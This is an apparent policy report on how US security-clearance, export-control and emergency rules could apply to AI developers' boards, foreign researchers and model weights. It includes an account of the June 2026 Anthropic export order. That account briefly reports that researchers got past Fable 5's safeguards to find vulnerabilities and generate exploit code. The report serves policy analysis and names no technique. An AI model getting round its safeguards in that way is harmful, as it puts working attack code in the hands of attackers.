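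In a manual for its own officials, DoD (2018) directs them to clear the chair of the board to the same level as the company. Section 117.7 does not mention the chair. If directors take turns as chair, everyone who could fill the post needs a clearance, although the company has to wait only for the current chair's. If a board has no chair, DCSA requires clearances for a majority of the directors.

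The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, is narrower than the Defense Department's and requires only the senior management official and the facility security officer to be cleared in every case. Requiring the chair to be cleared is therefore partly the Defense Department's choice, and the rules for AI developers could differ.

A corporation must also list all its other directors and officers. According to DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), ordinary directors, treasurers and vice presidents can usually be excluded from the clearance requirement. Shareholders do not normally need clearances, but one with significant control over the company might.

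### What an exclusion resolution promises

To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution with standard wording and sends DCSA a copy. In the eCFR's version, the board affirms that the person does not need classified information, will not get it, and can be kept from it in practice. The board also affirms that the person's position would not let them "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in classified contracts.

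A company can use locked rooms and separate networks to keep its promise that an excluded person won't have access to classified information. The promise that the person won't have power over classified work is harder to make for a founder with most of the votes, who could replace the people running that work. Another version of the exclusion resolution bars someone only from information classified at a higher level, so a director with a Secret clearance can read Secret reports at a company cleared for Top Secret.

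Only US citizens can receive these clearances, and naturalized citizens are eligible on the same terms as people born in the United States. A foreign director can stay on the board if the company excludes them from access to classified information and its foreign ties are otherwise acceptable, but they normally cannot be the chair or the senior management official.

DoD also requires a parent company to be excluded unless it has its own need for classified information. Excluding the immediate parent normally means excluding every company above it too. Each excluded parent must give the subsidiary full authority to act independently in protecting classified information. The parent can still set the subsidiary's budget or replace its chief executive.

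### When someone leaves or fails to get a clearance

A new chief executive or chair can take up the post before receiving a clearance, which takes about eight months on average at Top Secret. eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lets the board temporarily exclude the newcomer if a cleared employee can take over their security duties. The temporary resolution omits the promise about power, because the newcomer plainly has some. The facility security officer and the insider threat official cannot be temporarily excluded, so a company needs cleared successors ready for both posts.

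OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 would have tested these rules if the company had held a facility clearance. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair on the same day. Within a week, it had also appointed two interim chief executives in turn and agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI could have temporarily excluded each new leader from access to classified information, but it would have needed a cleared employee with enough authority to run security during the dispute.

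If the government makes a final decision to deny someone a clearance, the company must give that person's post to someone else or reduce the person's role enough to justify a permanent exclusion. A company that does neither no longer meets the conditions for its facility clearance, and DCSA can invalidate or revoke that clearance.

### Applying the rules to four developers

The table applies DCSA's usual practice to the boards as they stood in the first half of 2026. DCSA has not published any decisions about these people, and companies rarely disclose their directors' citizenship.

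| Company seeking clearance | Who would need a clearance | Who could probably be excluded | Foreign ties to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman as chief executive and Bret Taylor as chair | The other directors and the OpenAI Foundation | Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm has a joint venture with MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the chair or a majority of the board | The remaining directors and perhaps the trustees | Vas Narasimhan runs Novartis, a Swiss drug company |
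| Google Public Sector | The subsidiary's own chief executive and chair | Google, Alphabet and their directors | Few, unless the clearance also covered model development |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk as chief executive and chair | Most outside directors | Musk's other companies do business abroad, including in China |

All four would also need a cleared facility security officer and insider threat official.

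At OpenAI, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the corporation's board meetings as an observer. DCSA defines a parent company as the owner of a majority of the voting securities, so the foundation, which holds a minority stake, is not one. But the foundation controls who sits on the corporation's board, so DCSA would probably still insist on clearing or excluding it.

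Exclusion would limit the foundation's safety work. Kolter's committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it could not read classified test results or learn how the military uses the model on secret networks. Committee member Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, would probably be easy to clear, but he still could not share classified information with his uncleared colleagues.

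Anthropic's seven directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, and four people chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan. If the board had no chair, DCSA would require clearances for at least four of the seven. At least one of them would be someone the trust chose, because there are only three other directors. Narasimhan was born in the United States, so citizenship would not be an obstacle. But Novartis is a foreign company, so Anthropic would have to disclose his job there on SF 328.

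It is harder to tell whether the trustees would have to be cleared. They do not manage Anthropic, but they elect most of its directors, and section 117.7 covers people with indirect authority over management. DCSA cleared Anthropic while it had this trust, so the agency must have found an acceptable way to treat it. No public record shows whether the trustees hold clearances, are excluded, or were left off the list of key managers.

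Alphabet could confine these requirements to a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. If DCSA accepted the exclusion of its parent companies, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not need clearances for the subsidiary's work. However, the subsidiary's cleared leaders do not control how Google DeepMind trains the models. If a new regime covered the model weights themselves, Alphabet would also have to account for Demis Hassabis, the British head of DeepMind. He could not get a normal clearance, and Alphabet could hardly certify that he had no influence over the models.

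Musk would be even harder to exclude because he runs SpaceX and controls its votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that he had a Top Secret clearance but no access to some of SpaceX's most secret programs, because the company's lawyers had advised against applying for it. If the report is right, the government has accepted a controlling executive who cannot examine part of his company's work. An xAI subsidiary with its own cleared managers could use a similar arrangement, but Musk would still decide its budget and leadership.

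### What an excluded director cannot check

Suppose a Top Secret test finds that a developer's model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The cleared chief executive proposes to make a small change to the model and then release it to the public. An excluded director can vote on the release but cannot read the test results, question the testers about them or judge whether the change is enough. The director has to rely on the chief executive, whose judgment the board is supposed to check.

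This problem is more serious for an AI developer than for most defense contractors. A contractor's secret missile program may have little to do with its passenger aircraft, but a secret finding about a general-purpose model can concern the product that millions of people use. Officials could give the full board an unclassified summary, which would be enough for many decisions, but they would also decide what to leave out of it.

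Secrecy also complicates directors' legal duties. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet because they are incorporated there, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 court decision. Slawotsky (2024) argues that national security can be one of these "mission critical" risks. On this view, directors who fail to monitor it breach their duty of loyalty and lose both the usual protection for business judgments and the right to have the company cover their liability.

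*Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy* (Parella, 2026) also applies *Caremark* to national security and offers a framework for companies whose risks are real but only partly regulated. Its case study is Bitcoin mining, but AI developers fit the description too, since the industrial security program does not cover their weights. Neither argument means that every director must read classified documents. A court would be unlikely to punish directors for obeying secrecy laws, but it could ask whether they had arranged for anyone independent of management to review those documents on their behalf.

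SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rule would not bind its board.

### How defense contractors divide the work

Large defense contractors often assign board oversight of classified work to a committee. Lockheed Martin's board has a Classified Business and Security Committee of outside directors with clearances, and Boeing's has a Special Programs Committee. Their members can question managers about classified programs and tell the other directors whether they are satisfied, without revealing the details. Even a cleared member needs a reason to see information about a particular program, and access to the most restricted programs may be limited to a few people.

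A committee only partly solves the problem. In July 2025, Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics program that it could not describe to investors, so shareholders had little way to judge whether managers had made an avoidable mistake.

AI developers could copy the committee, but fewer of their directors would be obvious candidates for it. Defense contractors' boards often include retired generals and officials who have held clearances for decades, while most directors of AI developers come from technology, finance or medicine. Choosing only former officials would be quicker, but they might be less willing to challenge the agencies they used to work for.

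*The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) found related problems at contractors with foreign owners. These companies often have former spies and military officers on their boards, some with little business experience, and shareholders have limited power to remove these directors. Verstein argues that this weakens accountability, may raise costs for the government, and encourages a cozy relationship between agencies and contractors. About 400 companies had such boards in 2015, according to the Defense Department's reply to his records request.

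Verstein's evidence includes interviews with directors and officials, but he calls his conclusions tentative because the government keeps so much secret. He studied companies under security control agreements, special security agreements and proxy agreements, not those with a simple board resolution. Most AI developers would probably face lighter measures than the companies he studied, so his findings are a warning about what could happen to their boards under stricter ones.

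### Boards that exist to protect the public

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are supposed to put a public purpose ahead of profit when the two conflict. The nearest precedent is universities in the program, whose trustees also represent a wider purpose than profit. DoD requires clearances for a university's chair and any trustee who could temporarily serve as chair, while DCSA says some or all of the other trustees may be excluded. Universities have operated this way without giving the government a general right to choose their trustees.

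The comparison has limits. Most university trustees can do their jobs without knowing what happens in one secret laboratory, but an AI developer's trustees may need to know about a secret military use of its model, because that could be the kind of use they are meant to question.

One solution is to clear enough of the public's representatives to preserve their voting strength. If Anthropic formed a committee of three cleared directors, for example, the trust's appointees could hold two seats. The trustees could remain uncleared and judge their appointees on unclassified evidence. They would have to trust people whose work they could not fully examine, but management would not be their only source of information.

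The trust or foundation still chooses the ordinary American directors. Clearance rules do not let DCSA appoint or dismiss them, and a director excluded from classified information can still vote. The government has the most power over the chair and chief executive, who cannot be permanently excluded. If the company wants to keep its classified work, refusing either of them a clearance amounts to a veto.

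The veto could extend to other directors and trustees because DCSA must agree to each exclusion. Suppose a trustee publicly opposed military uses of a model. DCSA could decide that this trustee was able to "adversely affect" classified contracts, require a clearance, and then deny it. There appears to be no public case of the agency using the rules this way, and the wording is aimed at security risks, not policy disagreements. But the Pentagon has already treated Anthropic's limits on military use as a supply-chain risk, so the trustees would have reason to want a clear rule against denying clearances over policy views.

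### What review a refused person gets

The right to contest a refused clearance owes much to the case of William Greene, vice president and general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953, the government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist associations, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) that neither Congress nor the President had authorized a process in which he could not confront his accusers. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which still governs clearances in industry.

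Under that order, an applicant normally receives written reasons and can answer them, appear with a lawyer and question the witnesses against them, with exceptions for secret sources. An administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hears contested cases, and the losing side can go to an appeal board. Courts rarely reconsider the security judgment itself. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left such judgments largely to the executive branch.

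These protections belong to the applicant, so Anthropic's trust could not appeal for a director it had chosen. If the company excludes a director without a clearance application, the director has no refusal to contest. An appeal can also take longer than a company is willing to wait for a new chair.

Presidents can revoke or suspend clearances outside the normal process. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the revocation of any clearance held by Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs was an executive, and he resigned within days. SentinelOne could keep operating because few of its staff needed clearances. A developer whose whole business required a cleared chief executive would find it much harder to resist such an order.

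## What would happen to researchers who are not US citizens?

Researchers who are not US citizens cannot get personnel clearances, so a developer that moved its main research into a cleared enclave would have to leave most of them outside. Executive Order 12968 limits eligibility to citizens, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. Even long-term permanent residents are ineligible. Non-citizens can currently work with a developer's model weights in most cases, because the weights are unclassified and export controls apply only to some technology.

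### Limited access authorizations

The main exception is a limited access authorization, which lets a non-citizen see particular classified information without a clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* limits this access to information classified no higher than Secret. The authorization covers a single program or project and ends when that work ends. DCSA treats any access beyond it as a compromise of classified information.

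A Defense Department checklist, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), allows these authorizations only in "rare circumstances". The person must have an unusual skill that a specific project urgently needs, and there must be no suitable citizen who has a clearance or could get one. The person also cannot represent a foreign government.

Before applying, the company needs an export license or a written government decision that it may disclose the information to this person. The official responsible for the contract must endorse the application, and DCSA must receive an approved technology control plan. The person then undergoes a Tier 5 investigation, the type used for Top Secret clearances, even though they can see nothing above Secret. They get no interim access. The law firm Tully Legal says that the company must justify the authorization again at least once a year, and that the person cannot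 appeal if the government revokes it over their eligibility.

There appears to be no public count of these authorizations. The conditions suit one rare specialist much better than a research department. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,500 researchers were not citizens. The developer would have to argue 300 times that no citizen could do the job, even though many of the 300 would have similar skills. If the government classified the weights as Top Secret, even a successful argument would not get a researcher access to them.

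### When showing someone technology counts as an export

Outside classified work, export controls are the main legal limit on what foreign employees can see. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the Commerce Department treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rules count permanent residents as US persons, so researchers with green cards need no license, though they still cannot get a clearance.

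| Researcher | Clearance | Access to export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen | Eligible | No license needed |
| Permanent resident | Limited access authorization at most | No license needed |
| Visa holder from a partner country | Limited access authorization at most | Exceptions often remove the need for a license |
| Visa holder from China | Limited access authorization in theory | License needed for much controlled technology, and normally refused for military technology |

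An exemption covers research that scientists intend to publish. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that it generally applies only if the researchers have not agreed to secrecy for national security or commercial reasons. A developer could not rely on the exemption for weights and training methods that it keeps secret.

A model's answers may be controlled even if the model itself is not. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, illustrates this with a test of whether an unreleased model can help with weapons. The model might produce controlled technical information, and whoever runs the test would receive it.

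Companies in other industries manage deemed exports with technology control plans, which DCSA also requires at many companies with foreign owners. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Most plans rely on records of who opened which files. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that developers also log employees' prompts and the model's outputs, since a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

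Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. A plan that limits controlled work to a few roles can keep the number of applications low, but it cannot help if the government controls access to the model itself. In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly controlled access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to cut off its own foreign employees' access to them.

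### How many researchers this would affect

No frontier AI developer appears to publish how many of its researchers are citizens. The available figures, all as reported by Just Security, measure other things:

- About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, as of July 2023, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. This includes naturalized citizens, who can get clearances, and Americans who studied overseas.
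- Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, 38 percent took their first degree in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Five years earlier it was 29 percent. This describes authors at the conferences, not the staff of American companies.
- MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. The figure probably describes a select group of researchers rather than every AI graduate from China.

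Based on these figures, a citizens-only rule would very likely affect a large minority of researchers at some developers, and perhaps a majority. The figures can't settle whether it would be a minority or a majority, because people who moved to the United States as students may since have become citizens.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

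The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI found a recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors allege that the arrested employee planned to place more recorders. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

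Prosecutors later alleged that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also accuse him of looking for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and with the Saudi AI company Humain, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. His lawyers say that he is an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive, and that the government has no evidence he acted for Saudi intelligence.

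The charge does not allege espionage. In mid-November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that the defendant had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. But at a hearing on 24 November, they said they had found trade secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse said there was "no spy story" at that point and ordered the defendant's release on $1 million bond.

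The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported on 3 December that a judge was due to hear the request that day. His lawyer says he has complied fully with the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027, but the defense plans to seek a delay.

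Whatever the outcome, the case is a poor argument for relying on citizenship. His lawyers say that he had spent 15 years in the country, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was going through naturalization, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. The deemed-export rules would not have restricted him. The citizenship rule would have stopped him from getting a clearance only until he naturalized, and neither rule keeps employees out of ordinary conference rooms.

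### What developers already do

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Meanwhile, developers have built their own defenses, partly by hiring from those agencies.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation, which reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also uses turnstiles and tented areas to separate parts of its offices. Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its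 staff for signs of risk, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.

Anthropic's prospectus also warns that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and that foreign states could pressure employees after they join. Checking applicants' identities would help with false identities but not with later pressure from foreign states.

Much of this account comes from unnamed sources or the companies themselves, so it is better evidence of the companies' efforts than of their results. If the allegations about the OpenAI recordings are true, an employee recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks before a routine check found the recording device. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit spies, but a private employer cannot search the government's files on an applicant.

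### Vetting people according to their access

Khawam and Schnabel want to keep foreign researchers at American developers but check them more closely as their access increases. They propose roughly three levels:

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status, and a search of government restricted-party lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities | A review of travel, contacts, and business or financial ties with certain countries |
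| Copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from those for clearances, and continuous vetting |

The second level draws on the State Department's rules on military exports, under which nationality alone does not bar a foreign company's employees from some controlled information. An employee who regularly visits a country of concern or does business there would need closer review.

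California law complicates these checks. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Under a presidential memorandum from June 2026, agencies can help developers with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest the government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress override the state procedures for a few defined roles.

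Secret recommendations would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher could lose a job without learning why. People who are denied clearances normally get written reasons and a chance to respond. A fair version of the proposal would need to give researchers something similar.

Checks on foreign ties can also produce many false alarms. The first Trump administration's China Initiative charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year would have the regular travel and continuing contacts that reviewers look for. Judging whether those contacts mattered would take staff, and the Pentagon had only two people overseeing 27,000 academic research awards.

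The State Department normally refuses to license military technical data for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel accept that developers would probably still have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests under this proposal.

### The case for citizens only

Supporters of exclusion argue that vetting cannot predict what a foreign government will force someone to do. In a January 2026 letter, eleven senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, arguing that Chinese law compels citizens to help the intelligence services (*US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). On this view, an honest researcher with a clean record could still become a spy if officials threatened her family. The argument applies equally to AI developers.

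Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. She argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a foreign government could benefit just from learning what a developer is working on and with whom. The Information reported that administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after industry objected, according to Khawam and Schnabel.

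A citizenship rule is easier to apply than a judgment about someone's contacts, but it would not reliably identify the people a foreign government can threaten. It could admit a naturalized citizen whose parents live in Beijing and exclude a Canadian researcher with no ties to China.

Cleared US citizens, including Chung and Snowden, have also stolen secrets. Prosecutors accused two employees of Twitter, an uncleared company, of passing information about users to Saudi officials. One was a Saudi and the other, Ahmad Abouammo, was a US citizen, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. A citizens-only rule would have excluded his Saudi colleague but not him.

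These cases show that citizenship is not enough to rule out spying, not that it is irrelevant to the risk. Almost everyone with a clearance is a citizen, so almost every spy with a clearance will be too. A fair comparison would need the rates of spying among citizens and non-citizens with similar access, and no such figures appear to exist.

### What happens to the people who leave

Excluding researchers could also help the countries the rule is meant to guard against. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program.

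The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a scientist denied a grant over foreign affiliations still has the research idea and now has a reason to seek support elsewhere. China actively recruits researchers, including those with no previous ties to it. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) records a workshop speaker citing evidence that China's talent programs have been effective.

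None of this shows how many AI researchers would leave, or how many of them would go to China rather than the UK or Canada. But a researcher who left could take along years of experience in training models, which may stay useful longer than a stolen copy of one model's weights.

The size of the loss depends mainly on how many jobs the rule covers. If a developer redesigned its systems so that only 30 of its 1,500 researchers could copy the weights, it could probably find citizens for those 30 jobs, and the others could keep running experiments without being able to copy the model. If the rule covered everyone who uses an unreleased model, it would apply to most of the research staff. Either way, the developer would still have to monitor the citizens.

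## Could the government impose these duties on a developer that does not want them?

The industrial security program depends on consent, so a developer that never signs the security agreement has no duty to get its chief executive a security clearance, limit its investors' power or admit inspectors. To impose such duties on an unwilling developer, the government would have to classify the developer's model weights, find another law that applies, or persuade Congress to pass a new one.

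### Can the government classify private weights?

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, but that requirement is easier to meet because the list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

A developer owns the weights it trains with its own money. The government could buy the weights, but buying shares in the developer would not give it ownership of them, because a shareholder does not own the company's property. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the Trump administration has favored taking stakes in AI developers similar to its 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

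"Produced by or for" would cover a model that an agency paid a developer to train. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, made for national security customers, come closer to fitting that phrase than its commercial models do. A commercial model is not produced for the government just because an agency buys access to it.

The government's best argument would be that a model is under its control if the Commerce Department can decide who may use it, as the department did in June 2026. But the order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originates a private developer's weights. Reading control more broadly would also let officials classify any private technology that needs an export license, which would leave the limit with little meaning.

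President Carter's 1978 order on classification barred officials from classifying the product of private research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Later orders dropped that sentence but kept the general test. Privately trained weights therefore probably do not qualify for classification, although the government can classify its own findings about a model, such as the results of a secret test.

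A President could rewrite the order without Congress. But the order mainly binds officials and people who have signed agreements with the government, and an unwilling developer's staff would not have signed one.

A statute can go further. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it. In 1979, a federal court relied on the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had never held a clearance. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The act could cover a bomb design that a model produced. Applying it to the weights of a general-purpose model would be a much bigger step, because any such knowledge is mixed with everything else the model has learned.

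### Conditions on government purchases

The government can demand almost any security measure from a company that wants its money. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to put the requirements into its contracts. The framework must address insider threats, tampering and theft, among other risks, and it covers model weights, so it could protect weights that are unclassified. The department does not appear to have published a rule implementing the section, so it is unclear how strict the requirements will be or whether they will apply to a developer's commercial copies of its models.

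A developer can avoid these conditions, like the ownership disclosures under section 847, by not selling to the department. For the largest developers, the lost income would be small. The maximum value of Anthropic's 2025 award was less than 0.2 percent of the cash and short-term investments it held in September 2026.

The government could put more pressure on the developer by telling other contractors to avoid it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried this with Anthropic, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called his ban a "secondary boycott" and held that it exceeded his legal authority.

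### Defense production, invention secrecy and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions. He did not carry out the threat. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, so Anthropic could have argued that a model without those restrictions was a different product from the one it sold. Even a successful order would have secured a service for the military without requiring background checks on the company's directors.

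The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes. Developers also had to report how they protected their weights. These requirements are the closest the government has come to examining every leading developer's security without a contract. But a developer with weak security could have complied by describing it accurately, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

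The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it could harm national security. The government does not need an ownership interest in the invention, and the inventor can claim compensation. Around 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years. A developer can usually avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and it has little reason to apply for one on weights it already keeps as a trade secret.

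The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President wider powers over foreign dealings once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to stop a named foreign fund from buying a developer's shares. The act is poorly suited to domestic security, because an American engineer's access to an American company's servers is not normally a foreign transaction. It also bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the act would have been an even weaker basis for restricting access to AI models than the export control law the government used.

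### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while a small group of partners used Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

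Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

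The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

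Anthropic later tested the Amazon researchers' findings on eight other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight could produce the same attack code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

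After about two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organizations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. According to the company, the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often than before.

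Anthropic also made four commitments to the government: earlier access to its most important new models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. None requires the company to get security clearances for its executives or limit foreign investors. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

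### Is using a model an export?

The letter to Anthropic used an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The Commerce Department can send such notices privately and without first asking for public comment. It has often used them to stop chip exports to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter was far broader because it covered foreigners everywhere.

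It cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, covers exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review describes this as an odd basis for restricting people from every country, including allies. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

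The main legal difficulty is that people who use a model online receive only its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A "deemed export" inside the United States occurs only when the company releases technology or source code, and the department said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access is not a release. Harvard Law Review adds that the rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

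The government could reply that models are different because of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. A foreign company that asks enough questions can copy some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But distillation takes many questions and much more work, so the comparison with object code favors Anthropic. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

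Another theory is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a controlled cyber tool. This theory would support restricting those answers, but the letter applied to the two models as a whole.

The government has a stronger case for controlling the weights. Weights are technology in the ordinary sense, and an employee who can open or copy them receives that technology directly. A license requirement for weights could therefore bar many foreign researchers from a developer's most sensitive work, even if the developer had never signed a government contract. Rozenshtein warns that this could remove some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model. The Biden administration put certain weights on the control list, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping that rule.

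The government could impose more duties through license conditions. In return for permission to employ foreign researchers or serve customers abroad, the department could require a technology control plan, access records or limits on who may copy the weights. These duties would start to resemble the industrial security program. To avoid them, a developer would have to employ only American staff and give up foreign business, which would be very costly for a company like Anthropic. But the department would have no clear basis for conditions unrelated to exports, such as requiring an American board chair to hold a security clearance.

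No court has ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future challenge would be difficult because the 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A developer would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the department's powers.

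Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, an ordinary license application can go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments for review.

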